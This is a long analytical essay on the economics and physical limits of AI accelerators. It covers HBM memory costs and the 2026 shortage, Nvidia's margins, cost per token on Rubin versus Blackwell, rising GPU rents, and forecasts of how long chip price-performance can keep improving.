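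From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became 8.75 times as fast, while memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. But bandwidth outpaced 16-bit arithmetic, which became only four times as fast. The gap between arithmetic and memory therefore affects developers who use short number formats more than those who still train at 16 bits.

Stacking also makes memory more expensive. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks would work. One failed layer wastes all the other dies in the stack, so taller stacks hold more but cost more per gigabyte.

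Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the B200's HBM at $2,900, its packaging at $1,100 and its logic dies at less than 15% of the total, or under $960. Bajarin's model gives a similar logic cost of about $1,120, based on 208 billion transistors at $5.40 per billion. Doubling the price of HBM would therefore raise the B200's production cost by 45%, compared with around 15% for doubling the cost of every transistor.

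Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending across all the AI chips it tracks rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%. Total spending on components grew by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that. Rick Tsai, the chief executive of the chip designer MediaTek, puts memory at about half the component cost of an AI chip, according to TrendForce (2026).

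### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM's share was already growing before memory became scarce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM and most of the world's ordinary DRAM. As they moved production to HBM, ordinary DRAM ran short as well. In July 2026, Sims reported in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that memory prices had increased fivefold since the previous year. In February, the research firm Gartner had forecast that combined DRAM and solid-state drive prices would rise only 130% by the end of 2026.

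HBM prices have risen far less so far. According to the investor newsletter streetsignal, Samsung and SK Hynix raised the price of HBM3E, the type used in Blackwell, by nearly 20% for delivery in 2026. This adds about $580, or 9%, to the cost of a B200. But if ordinary memory stays so profitable, the manufacturers have good reason to ask for much more in their next HBM contracts.

SK Hynix has repeatedly said that the shortage will last until 2030. In March, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, said that the industry's supply of wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). In August, at the groundbreaking of a factory in Indiana, the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the shortage would last until the end of 2030 (Eastmoney, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*,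 2026). SK Hynix profits when customers believe this, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. Customers do seem to believe it, since by October the company had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

The shortage is already affecting chip design. Nvidia is reportedly testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 and 256 gigabytes of memory, far less than the planned terabyte, and some versions use HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) notes that cloud companies may have to rethink how many GPUs they need for large models. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1,488 gigabytes at 4 bits. They would fit on two Rubin Ultras with a terabyte each but would need eight with 192 gigabytes each,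 before counting the memory the model needs while it runs.

### What new factories could change

Much of the current price of memory is due to scarcity, as SK Hynix's accounts show. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. Its costs were about a fifth of its revenue, so it could have sold the same memory at a fifth of the price and roughly broken even. These figures cover all its products, and HBM alone may be less profitable, but they leave a lot of room for prices to fall.

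Memory makers are adding capacity. SK Hynix plans to finish an HBM packaging and testing plant in South Korea by the end of 2027, and Samsung and Micron expect new factories to start production by 2028. SK Hynix's Indiana plant is due by 2030. The shortage could end sooner if demand falls. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

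New memory factories could make HBM cheaper again by lowering the price of the DRAM in each stack, even if HBM's bandwidth continued to lag behind arithmetic speed. They won't make SRAM cells smaller, lengthen the edge of a die or make tall stacks easier to assemble.

More capacity or a serious competitor to TSMC could lower wafer prices, but probably not enough to bring back the old trend in transistor costs. If an A16 wafer cost only $4,300 more than a 3 nm wafer, to cover the more expensive equipment, its price would be about $23,300 instead of the rumoured $45,000. With 1.27 times the density, each transistor would then cost about 3% less than on N3E, whereas advancing two nodes used to make transistors about 50% cheaper.

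The end of the memory shortage could make AI chips seem to improve faster than they do. If HBM prices fell around 2030 and sellers passed on the saving, price-performance would jump even if the chips stayed the same.

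## How much of a new chip's gain reaches the buyer?

According to early figures, Nvidia's Rubin produces almost three times as much text as the GB200 at ordinary speeds. It costs its owner nearly twice as much per hour, so the same amount of text costs about a third less. Companies that rent chips did worse in 2026, because rents rose even for old chips. Meanwhile, the average price of AI-generated text fell.

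These results differ because several sellers can each keep part of the gain from a better chip. Nvidia sells the chip, a cloud company rents it out, and an AI company sells the output.

### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after production costs, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. It would sell for $25,600 at a 75% margin and $12,800 at a 50% margin, so a cut from 75% to 50% would give buyers twice the performance per dollar from the same chip. Price-performance would take about a year and three-quarters to double at the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The gain from cutting the margin would be a one-off, though, and if a seller raised its margin from 50% to 75%, buyers would see no gain from a chip that doubled performance per dollar of production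 cost.

Neither has happened recently. Nvidia's margin was 74.6% in the quarter ending October 2024 (Nvidia, 2025) and 74.8% two years later, so changes in margin explain almost none of the growth between those dates. The margin dipped to 72.4% in mid-2025 and recovered to 75.0% in July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). If production costs had stayed the same, that recovery would have raised prices by 10%. These figures cover the whole company, but data centres bring in about 93% of its revenue.

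Nvidia expects a margin of only 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, mainly because memory has become expensive and each Rubin chip carries 288 gigabytes of it. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia is also still filling orders at old prices, according to *Nvidia Aktie*, an article on a German stock market site. New prices take effect in the next fiscal year, when Nvidia expects its margin to recover to between 72% and 73% (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*).

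A fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% could mean that prices have dropped by 12%, if production costs are unchanged. It could also mean that costs have risen by 13% while prices have stayed the same, in which case buyers have only avoided a price increase for now.

Nvidia could even earn more per chip at a lower margin. If the price of HBM doubled, the B200's production cost would rise by 45% to about $9,280. To get a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia would have to charge about $33,700, or 32% more than before. Its gross profit per chip would rise from $19,200 to about $24,500, and the buyer would get 24% less performance per dollar. The example is hypothetical, but *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a Korean press report that the price of HBM4 will double in 2027.

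Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts. If those contracts fix the price, Nvidia's costs will stay high for a while after the shortage ends.

### What Rubin costs to run

Ibarra and colleagues estimate Rubin's total cost of ownership, including power and buildings, at $3.57 per GPU per hour, compared with $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300. These costs include Nvidia's margin, which the owner pays, but not the profit of a company that rents the chip out.

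To compare chips on the work they do, divide this cost by the output:

cost per token = cost per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per GPU-hour

A chip's output depends on how fast each user wants the text. The chip can read a model's weights from memory once for a whole batch of users. Larger batches lower the cost per token, but each user gets tokens more slowly. Ibarra and colleagues found that at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as those of a GB200 running software from July 2026, and at 200 to 250 tokens per second, about a third as much.

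Very fast text remains expensive even on Rubin. At 350 tokens per second per user, a speed no Blackwell system in the comparison could reach, a million tokens cost $4.18. At $3.57 per GPU-hour, that means each GPU produces about 237 tokens per second, less than the 350 that one user receives.

The next table compares these results with Rubin's peak figures. The last column divides each gain by 1.94, the ratio of the two chips' hourly costs. The gains in text per GPU are calculated backwards from the cost per token. The gain in memory bandwidth uses Nvidia's final figure of 19.2 terabytes per second. Ibarra and colleagues gave a gain of 2.8, but they wrote before Nvidia lowered the figure from 22.

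| Rubin compared with the GB200 | Per GPU | Per dollar of ownership cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (final specification) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Peak 8-bit or 4-bit operations | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Text at up to 100 tokens per second per user | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Text at 200 to 250 tokens per second per user | 5.8 | 3 |

At ordinary generation speeds, Rubin's gain in text output over Blackwell falls between its gains in memory bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic, so peak 4-bit speed slightly overstates its advantage. At high generation speeds, peak 4-bit speed understates the advantage, because Rubin's output drops less sharply than Blackwell's as batches shrink. For 16-bit training, Rubin provides about 18% less peak arithmetic per dollar than the GB200, so it is worse value unless its memory and links make up the difference.

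Nvidia also charges buyers for much of the gain. Kress said the company could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data centre with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. Rubin produces about twice as much text per megawatt as Blackwell's GB300 at ordinary speeds, but Nvidia's revenue per megawatt is 1.6 times as high, so a dollar paid to Nvidia buys only about 1.25 times as much text. Most buyers probably get more than that, because the $40 billion includes extra processors from Groq, a chip company Nvidia has partnered with, and Jensen Huang said on the same call that most data centres wouldn't need them. Some of the extra revenue also goes to memory makers.

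### Where the tenfold claim comes from

CoreWeave's chart shows a tenfold gain in text generated per megawatt over a GB200 running 2025 software. That figure is for about 150 tokens per second per user, where the gap is widest.

Ibarra and colleagues calculated the cost per token against both the old baseline and their own newer one. Against the GB200 of 2025, Rubin is a little over 2 times cheaper at low speeds, nearly 8 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second and 5 times cheaper at 200. Against the GB200 of July 2026, it is 1.5 times cheaper at low speeds and 3 times cheaper at 200. The hardware and its hourly cost are the same in both baselines, so the difference must come mostly from software:

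- at low speeds, 2.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.4
- at 200 tokens per second, 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7

In about a year, better software cut the cost of generating text on the same chip by roughly 30% to 40%. Part of the drop may come from differences in testing, because CoreWeave measured the old baseline and SemiAnalysis the new one. Price-performance figures based on peak speed don't include these gains. Software gains could continue for a while even if new chips stopped improving, but they eventually run out on any one chip because software can't push it beyond its peak speed.

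Comparing Rubin with the GB200 as each was at launch, as CoreWeave did, counts some of the gain from software as a gain from hardware. Rubin can run the kernels that programmers wrote for Blackwell, so it started with a year of software work that the GB200 didn't have. The comparison seems fair in that Rubin's software is young too, but a company choosing between the two chips in 2026 would run current software on either one.

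All the Rubin results come from unverified tests by CoreWeave. The tests used DeepSeek R1, an older model, with one question and one answer per session. Ibarra and colleagues expect larger models and long agent sessions to suit Rubin better because it has more memory. Nvidia promised to submit verifiable results to InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, by the end of September 2026. The gains of 1.5 and 3 times are provisional until results from production racks confirm them, and the true gains could be higher.

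Nvidia's own claims are much larger. On the August call, Kress said that Rubin cut the cost of a token 35-fold compared with the GB300, without naming a model or a speed. Four months earlier, Nvidia's *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026) had claimed the same 35-fold reduction for Blackwell Ultra over Hopper. If both claims held, tokens would be 1,225 times cheaper after two generations. The earlier page also claims up to 50 times the output per megawatt, which appears to be the product of two other figures it lists, almost 5 times the throughput and over 10 times the speed for each user. A customer who only wants as much text as possible would get only the almost fivefold gain in throughput.

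### Rents in 2026

A company that owns its chips gets the whole saving from a cheaper token, but many AI companies rent theirs. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article based on Silicon Data figures, an H100 cost just under $2 an hour to rent in January and close to $3 in August. The B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

A company that swapped a rented H100 in January for a rented B200 in August paid about 2.8 times as much per hour. It got about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed, so its computing power per dollar fell by almost a fifth. If it could use each chip's shortest number format, it got 4.5 times the speed, or about 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar.

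Rental figures from Ornn Data rise more steeply. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases since January of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which uses the same data, gives 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. It describes the 9% to 143% range as the gap between actual rents and what they would be if chips lost value evenly over six years. At least one article probably misreports the data, but both show that rents rose.

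The increase was also recent and uneven. H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23% in the first quarter before recovering, and Tunguz wrote on 4 August that B200 rents had stayed flat. If Ornn's later figures are right, nearly all of the increase in B200 rents came in less than three months. H200 rents rose most, perhaps because renters wanted the chip's larger and faster memory.

Long-term contracts became more expensive too. Kress said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer. She also said rents for the B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia benefits when customers believe that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes the largest increase rather than a typical one. But the independent rental figures also show rents rising.

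These rents are far above the cost of ownership. The B200's August rent was about three times the cost of owning a GB200, a very similar chip, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $1.84 an hour. Not all of the difference is profit, since rents also cover idle hours and many customers pay lower rates under older contracts. Even so, renters would gain more from rents falling to the cost of ownership than owners gain from switching from the GB200 to Rubin at ordinary speeds.

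Nvidia now also takes a share of some cloud companies' rental income. It guarantees them a minimum revenue from part of a data centre and in return gets a cut of any revenue above that minimum.

### Why text got cheaper while chips got more expensive to rent

Kress also said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Rents could rise at the same time because a chip's earnings depend on how much it produces as well as on the price of a token:

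revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per GPU-hour × price per token

Suppose better software and more efficient models triple the number of tokens a chip produces, and the price per token falls by 60%. The chip then brings in 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as much revenue as before, so an AI company can afford to pay 20% more rent for it.

This only works if customers buy the extra tokens. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that one reason for the higher rents is the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. Huang said in August that an AI agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. He has a commercial interest in selling chips, but agents do use many more tokens than a single answer requires, because they repeatedly plan, call tools and check their work. We can't tell from the rental figures how much of the new demand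 comes from agents.

To make up for a 60% fall in the price of tokens, a chip would have to produce 2.5 times as many. A year of software improvements raised the GB200's output by less than that at the speeds where the gain can be calculated, and the price fell in only about six months. Newer chips and cheaper models must account for some of the rest of the fall, unless AI companies have accepted lower profits.

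An average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models. Tunguz calculates that the most expensive models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest group but score only about a fifth higher on an intelligence index. If customers split their tokens equally between a model at $13 per million tokens and another at $1, they would pay an average of $7 per million. If they then used the cheaper model for 90% of their tokens, the average would fall by 69% to $2.20, even though neither model's price had changed.

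Prices for the most capable models have gone up. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 5, while OpenAI cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A lower average price for text therefore doesn't mean that the most capable models have become cheaper, and it is weak evidence about the underlying hardware.

### What rising rents for old chips mean

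The rent for an old chip should normally fall when a better one arrives. If Rubins were plentiful and rented for their ownership cost of $3.57 an hour, GB200 owners could charge only about $1.23 an hour without losing customers, because a Rubin produces 2.9 times as much text.

In 2026 buyers often couldn't switch to new chips because there weren't enough of them. In November, new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which cites Taiwanese supply chain sources. Nvidia said in August that it expected supply to fall short of demand until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reported record monthly rents of 87,000 yuan for an H100 server in September. One customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server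 for a three-month rental and still couldn't find any.

When new chips are this scarce, the rent for an old one depends on what its output is worth to the customer who needs it most. An H100's rent can therefore rise even though newer chips do the same work for much less, so the increase doesn't show that newer chips are barely better. H100 and B200 rents also fell together early in the year and later rose together, which suggests that changes in demand mattered more than the age of the chip.

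High rents show that old chips aren't obsolete yet, which affects how many years their owners can spread the purchase cost over. Whether the chips stay useful once supply catches up depends mainly on running costs. Suppose a GB200 and its share of the cooling and networking draw 2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power would cost 20 cents an hour, so at a rent of $1.23 an hour the owner would keep the chip running, even though the rent no longer covered the $1.84 cost of ownership. A data centre that can't get more power might still replace it, because Rubin would produce more text from the same power.

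## How long can AI chips keep improving?

AI chips could probably become more than a hundred times as energy-efficient as they are now before reaching physical limits. The methods behind recent gains will run out well before then, and their replacements may cost too much to improve price-performance. In December 2025 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that the worthwhile gains were already over. Nvidia has since released a new generation of chips, which we can use to test his argument.

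### Dettmers's case that GPUs are finished

Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and developed widely used methods for running models on numbers with fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his view, later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, a circuit that moves blocks of data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

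The evidence doesn't fit the date of the supposed peak. Two of these features came before it, since the P100 did 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and the V100 had matrix units in 2017. In May 2022 The Next Platform put street prices at about $7,500 for a V100 and $10,000 for an A100. The A100 is about 2.5 times as fast at 16 bits, so it gave nearly twice as much arithmetic per dollar. This comparison understates the gain, because sellers had already marked down the V100 to compete with newer chips that were better value. The GB200 later gave 76% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the H100, a gain that doesn't depend on using a shorter number format.

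Dettmers has a stronger case about the kind of gains these were. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes specialisation as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily". It adds that GPU gains have generally come with higher prices and energy use, unlike those of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. Dettmers also predicted that further changes to number formats would trade memory against speed. Rubin's 3-bit format does this, saving memory but running at half the speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

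Dettmers also argues that physics limits how fast chips can get data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from memory, and the efficiency of moving it improves more slowly. He says that a chip doing 10 million trillion operations per second, nearly 300 times Rubin's 4-bit speed, would be easy to build but useless, because memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

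Moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules and that of reading a single bit from DRAM at about 5. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as one operation on it. But data movement can still improve. HBM bandwidth grew 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, though bandwidth per dollar of ownership cost grew only about 1.2-fold from the GB200 to Rubin.

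Dettmers argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computing. Exponentially better GPUs used to provide it, but now developers have to pay for the growth themselves. He thought they had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further growth became physically infeasible.

A rough calculation suggests how close the physical limits are. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. If they ran for 100 days at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed (both figures are assumptions), the training took

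100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.3 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI study, moving data becomes a bottleneck in training runs beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace they would grow from Astra's size to 10²⁸ FLOP in a little under two years. That is close to Dettmers's date, but runs could still grow beyond that point. The study's harder limit, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, comes from latency. Each training step has to pass through the model's layers in order, and beyond a certain point adding chips doesn't make the step faster. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a range for the same limit that starts at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the same pace, runs would reach these two levels in five to seven years.

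Developers are also still buying more chips. The Next Web (2026) reports Huang's claim that another 400,000 GPUs will follow.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads the work on kernels at Together AI, which runs models for customers. The company's summary of his reply, *Research POV* (2025), gives two main reasons to expect more progress. The first is that today's best training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. The second is that current models lag behind the latest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips.

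At 20% utilisation, perfect software could make training five times as fast, equal to about four years of hardware progress at 49% a year. Nobody will get the full gain, because chips always spend some time waiting for data and for one another. The low utilisation in inference may even support Dettmers, who again based his case on the difficulty of moving data between memory and processor when the two men debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). If inference uses only 5% of a chip's arithmetic capacity because the rest is waiting for memory, better kernels can recover only part of the other 95%.

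Results from 2026 support Fu on software. In about a year, programmers raised the GB200's text output by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, depending on speed. Astra also fits his point about lag, since OpenAI released it nearly two years after Nvidia first shipped Blackwell in volume. If the next lag is as long, models trained on Rubin will arrive around 2028, even if no better chip follows. Huang went further and declared that Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence. The Next Web points out that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Astra's training helps Nvidia sell chips. Astra's abilities also depend on OpenAI's methods, so they don't show how much the newer hardware contributed.

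Fu shows that AI can keep improving for some years on chips that already exist. Dettmers makes a separate claim, that the chips themselves have stopped improving, and Rubin only partly supports it. Per dollar of ownership cost, Rubin produces 1.5 to 3 times as much text as the GB200 but does about 18% less 16-bit arithmetic. Dettmers has therefore been right so far about training at 16 bits, but he was wrong about inference.

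### A forecast from transistor size and core count

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to put a date on the limit in 2022. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes their model, which they fitted to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It works in three steps:

1. It relates a GPU's peak 32-bit speed to the size of its transistors and the number of its cores.
2. It extends the past trend in transistor size until transistors can't shrink any more, most likely somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is roughly the size of a silicon atom.
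3. It lets the number of cores keep growing on a fixed number of transistors until each core has as few as it can work with. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 per core, or 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different values for both limits. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and speed stops growing in 2033. The model predicts that progress will end between 2027 and 2035, at speeds of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

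These dates depend on treating the name of a process node as a physical size. The two used to shrink together, but Ho and colleagues note that gates on a 3 nm node are about 48 nanometres apart. An industry roadmap they cite projects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037. Node names could therefore reach 0.7 nm while most of the transistor stays far larger than an atom. The model also assumes that the old rate of shrinking continues, and it leaves out stacked chips.

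Rubin may already have reached the bottom of the predicted range. It has 28,672 cores, and if each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2 gigahertz, the total is about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. But Rubin's matrix units, which the model excludes, do 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Rubin has about 11.7 million transistors per core, far more than the model's minimum. Designers have used transistors for matrix units and memory rather than for more cores, so the predicted ceiling applies to arithmetic that they have largely stopped trying to speed up.

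The model also can't predict speed per dollar. In the comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, its creators said they had wanted to forecast this but found prices too hard to project. Their report does give a final figure of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but that is roughly the total computation one of these GPUs would perform in three years, so the figure seems to leave out the GPU's price.

### How efficient can a chip get?

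Ho and colleagues asked how many operations an ordinary digital chip could ever do with one joule of energy. CMOS, the technology in their title, is the standard way of building such chips. Nearly all the energy goes on switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

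The first part starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat. A reliable transistor needs ten to a hundred times that minimum. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and in a typical circuit about a tenth of them switch at once, so an operation requires at least 30 transistors switching. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. For the wires, Ho and colleagues assume that each could be between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, compared with about 240 today, and that the voltage could fall from around 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

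The paper then draws random values from these ranges many times, giving a central result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. It assumes that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹², so there was room for a 207-fold improvement.

At the rate cited for past GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that limit around 2044. The limit is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, which puts the date between 2037 and 2050. Later chips are still far from the limit. At full power, Rubin could still improve about 170-fold at 16 bits and about 300-fold at 4 bits. There is more room at 4 bits because chips have gained less from shorter numbers than the calculation assumes.

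The estimate depends most on the assumption that all the energy stored in transistors and wires turns into heat whenever they switch. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle beat the limit, but they require a very different chip design.

Ho and colleagues also count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out the energy used to fetch data from memory. At their limit, a 16-bit operation would take about 0.0034 picojoules. If reading a number from DRAM still took 80 picojoules, a chip would have to use each number more than 23,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the read. Dettmers's concern about memory will therefore matter long before arithmetic reaches its limit.

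Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues compare the $30,000 price of an H100 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it uses over five years. If the chip became free but its efficiency stayed the same, the combined cost would fall from about $33,000 to $3,000, making computing only 11 times cheaper.

### What Nvidia could add by 2028

Feynman, the generation that Nvidia plans for 2028, would reportedly combine a new process node with stacked dies, new memory and optical links.

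TSMC's A16 node moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. TSMC claims up to 1.1 times the density of the previous node. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if the better wiring let a chip run at 5% lower voltage, it would save about 10% of that energy. These gains are useful, but at the rumoured price of A16 wafers, each transistor would cost more than on the previous node.

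Stacking dies shortens the distance data has to travel. Slides that Hennessy presented at Stanford University in 2026 describe HBM as the first use of this kind of packaging. In the figures Ho and colleagues collected, sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules and sending it off the chip takes 1 to 10. If sending a bit to the die directly above takes no more energy than sending it across a chip, stacking would save 40% to 94% of the energy of going off the chip. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate that transistor density will rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works without much overhead. But stacking two hot processors forces twice as much heat out through the same area. Stacking also doesn't make transistors cheaper, because the manufacturer still has to make every die.

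HBM4 doubled the number of connections per stack. If HBM5 doubles it again and each connection runs as fast as Rubin's, eight stacks would carry about 38 terabytes per second instead of 19. This estimate may be optimistic, given the trouble that memory makers had with Rubin.

Optical links carry data as light through glass fibre and work over much longer distances than fast copper connections. If optical links between racks ran as fast as the links inside a Rubin rack, data would move between racks almost seven times as fast as it does now, and developers could spread a model over many more GPUs. Dettmers expected rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027. The reported delay of Nvidia's larger Kyber rack to 2028 fits that timing, but the reported cause was a manufacturing problem rather than a physical limit.

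Any of these chips may ship with lower performance than planned. SemiAnalysis wrote that Rubin would do 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. The final figure is 35,000 trillion, or 30% less.

### Different kinds of chip

Chips that only run trained models can leave out circuits for training and scientific work. Some, such as Groq's, also keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM instead of reading them from HBM for every token. This makes them very fast for each user, but SRAM takes up too much space for large models. At 0.021 square micrometres per cell, an 800-square-millimetre die filled entirely with SRAM would hold about 4.8 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,488 gigabytes and would fill more than 300 such dies. Groq's chips are already on sale as additions to Nvidia's systems.

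Computing in memory goes further and does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. The energy it could save depends on how often a chip uses each number after fetching it. Based on the energy figures above, fetching takes nearly all the energy if the chip uses each number once, but only about a third if it uses each number a thousand times. Computing in memory could therefore save far more when a chip generates text for a few users than when it trains a model or serves a large batch.

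Most analogue designs also compute in memory. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell (how easily current flows through it). Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so an array of cells does many multiplications and additions in one step. But electrical noise makes the results less exact, and converting them to digital numbers takes energy and space on the chip.

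Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light, which loses very little energy in transit. But they have to convert signals between light and electricity, and their memory is still electronic, so they would need to do a lot of arithmetic between conversions to save energy overall.

Ho and colleagues exclude all three approaches from their calculation, so any of them could in principle exceed the limit they calculated. Nvidia's roadmap to 2028 doesn't include analogue or photonic computing. A new accelerator takes years to design and needs new software, so neither technology is likely to affect the average purchase before the 2030s.

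### Three possible futures

The table shows how much the growth rate matters over ten years.

| Future | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 40–50% | 1.7–2.1 years | 29- to 58-fold |
| Slower growth | 15–20% | 3.8–5 years | 4- to 6-fold |
| Plateau | Near zero | None | Little or none |

The older trend of 33% a year lies between the first two rows.

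Rubin alone could support any of these futures. Spread over the one and three-quarter years between the two chips' first volume shipments, the gains per dollar of ownership cost from the GB200 to Rubin are as follows:

| What a dollar of ownership cost buys | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations | −11% |
| Memory bandwidth | 12% |
| Text at ordinary speeds | 26% |
| Peak 8-bit or 4-bit operations | 40% |
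| Text at high speeds | 87% |

Predictions of continued growth have the best track record. Price-performance in bit-operations grew 49% a year over nine years, and Rubin sustained a 40% annual rate for 8-bit operations. To keep that pace until its Feynman generation, Nvidia would have to double performance per dollar again in about two years. It has little left to gain from number formats with fewer bits, and the next two manufacturing nodes make transistors more expensive. Nvidia could still achieve the doubling with better memory and links between chips, or with a one-off cut in its profit margin.

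Growth will be slower if no new feature matches the gains from matrix units and short formats. Epoch AI found that without those features, speed at 32 bits still doubled about every 2.3 years, or grew 35% a year. But that growth relied heavily on smaller transistors, which no longer get cheaper. In the table above, Rubin's yearly gains in memory bandwidth (12%) and in text at ordinary speeds (26%) lie on either side of the 15% to 20% range. Better power efficiency from new nodes, faster memory and wider use of 8-bit and 4-bit training could keep price-performance growing at about that rate. The energy limit wouldn't prevent this, since even if operations per joule grew 20% every year, it would take nearly 30 years to get from Rubin's level at 16 bits to the limit.

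There is also some evidence for a plateau, which may already have begun for developers who train at 16 bits. Without the gains from number formats, chip area and power, performance grew only about 6% a year from the H100 to Rubin. But part of Rubin's high cost comes from the memory shortage and Nvidia's margin, both of which could shrink. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's dates are weaker evidence because their model leaves out the circuits that perform most AI computation.

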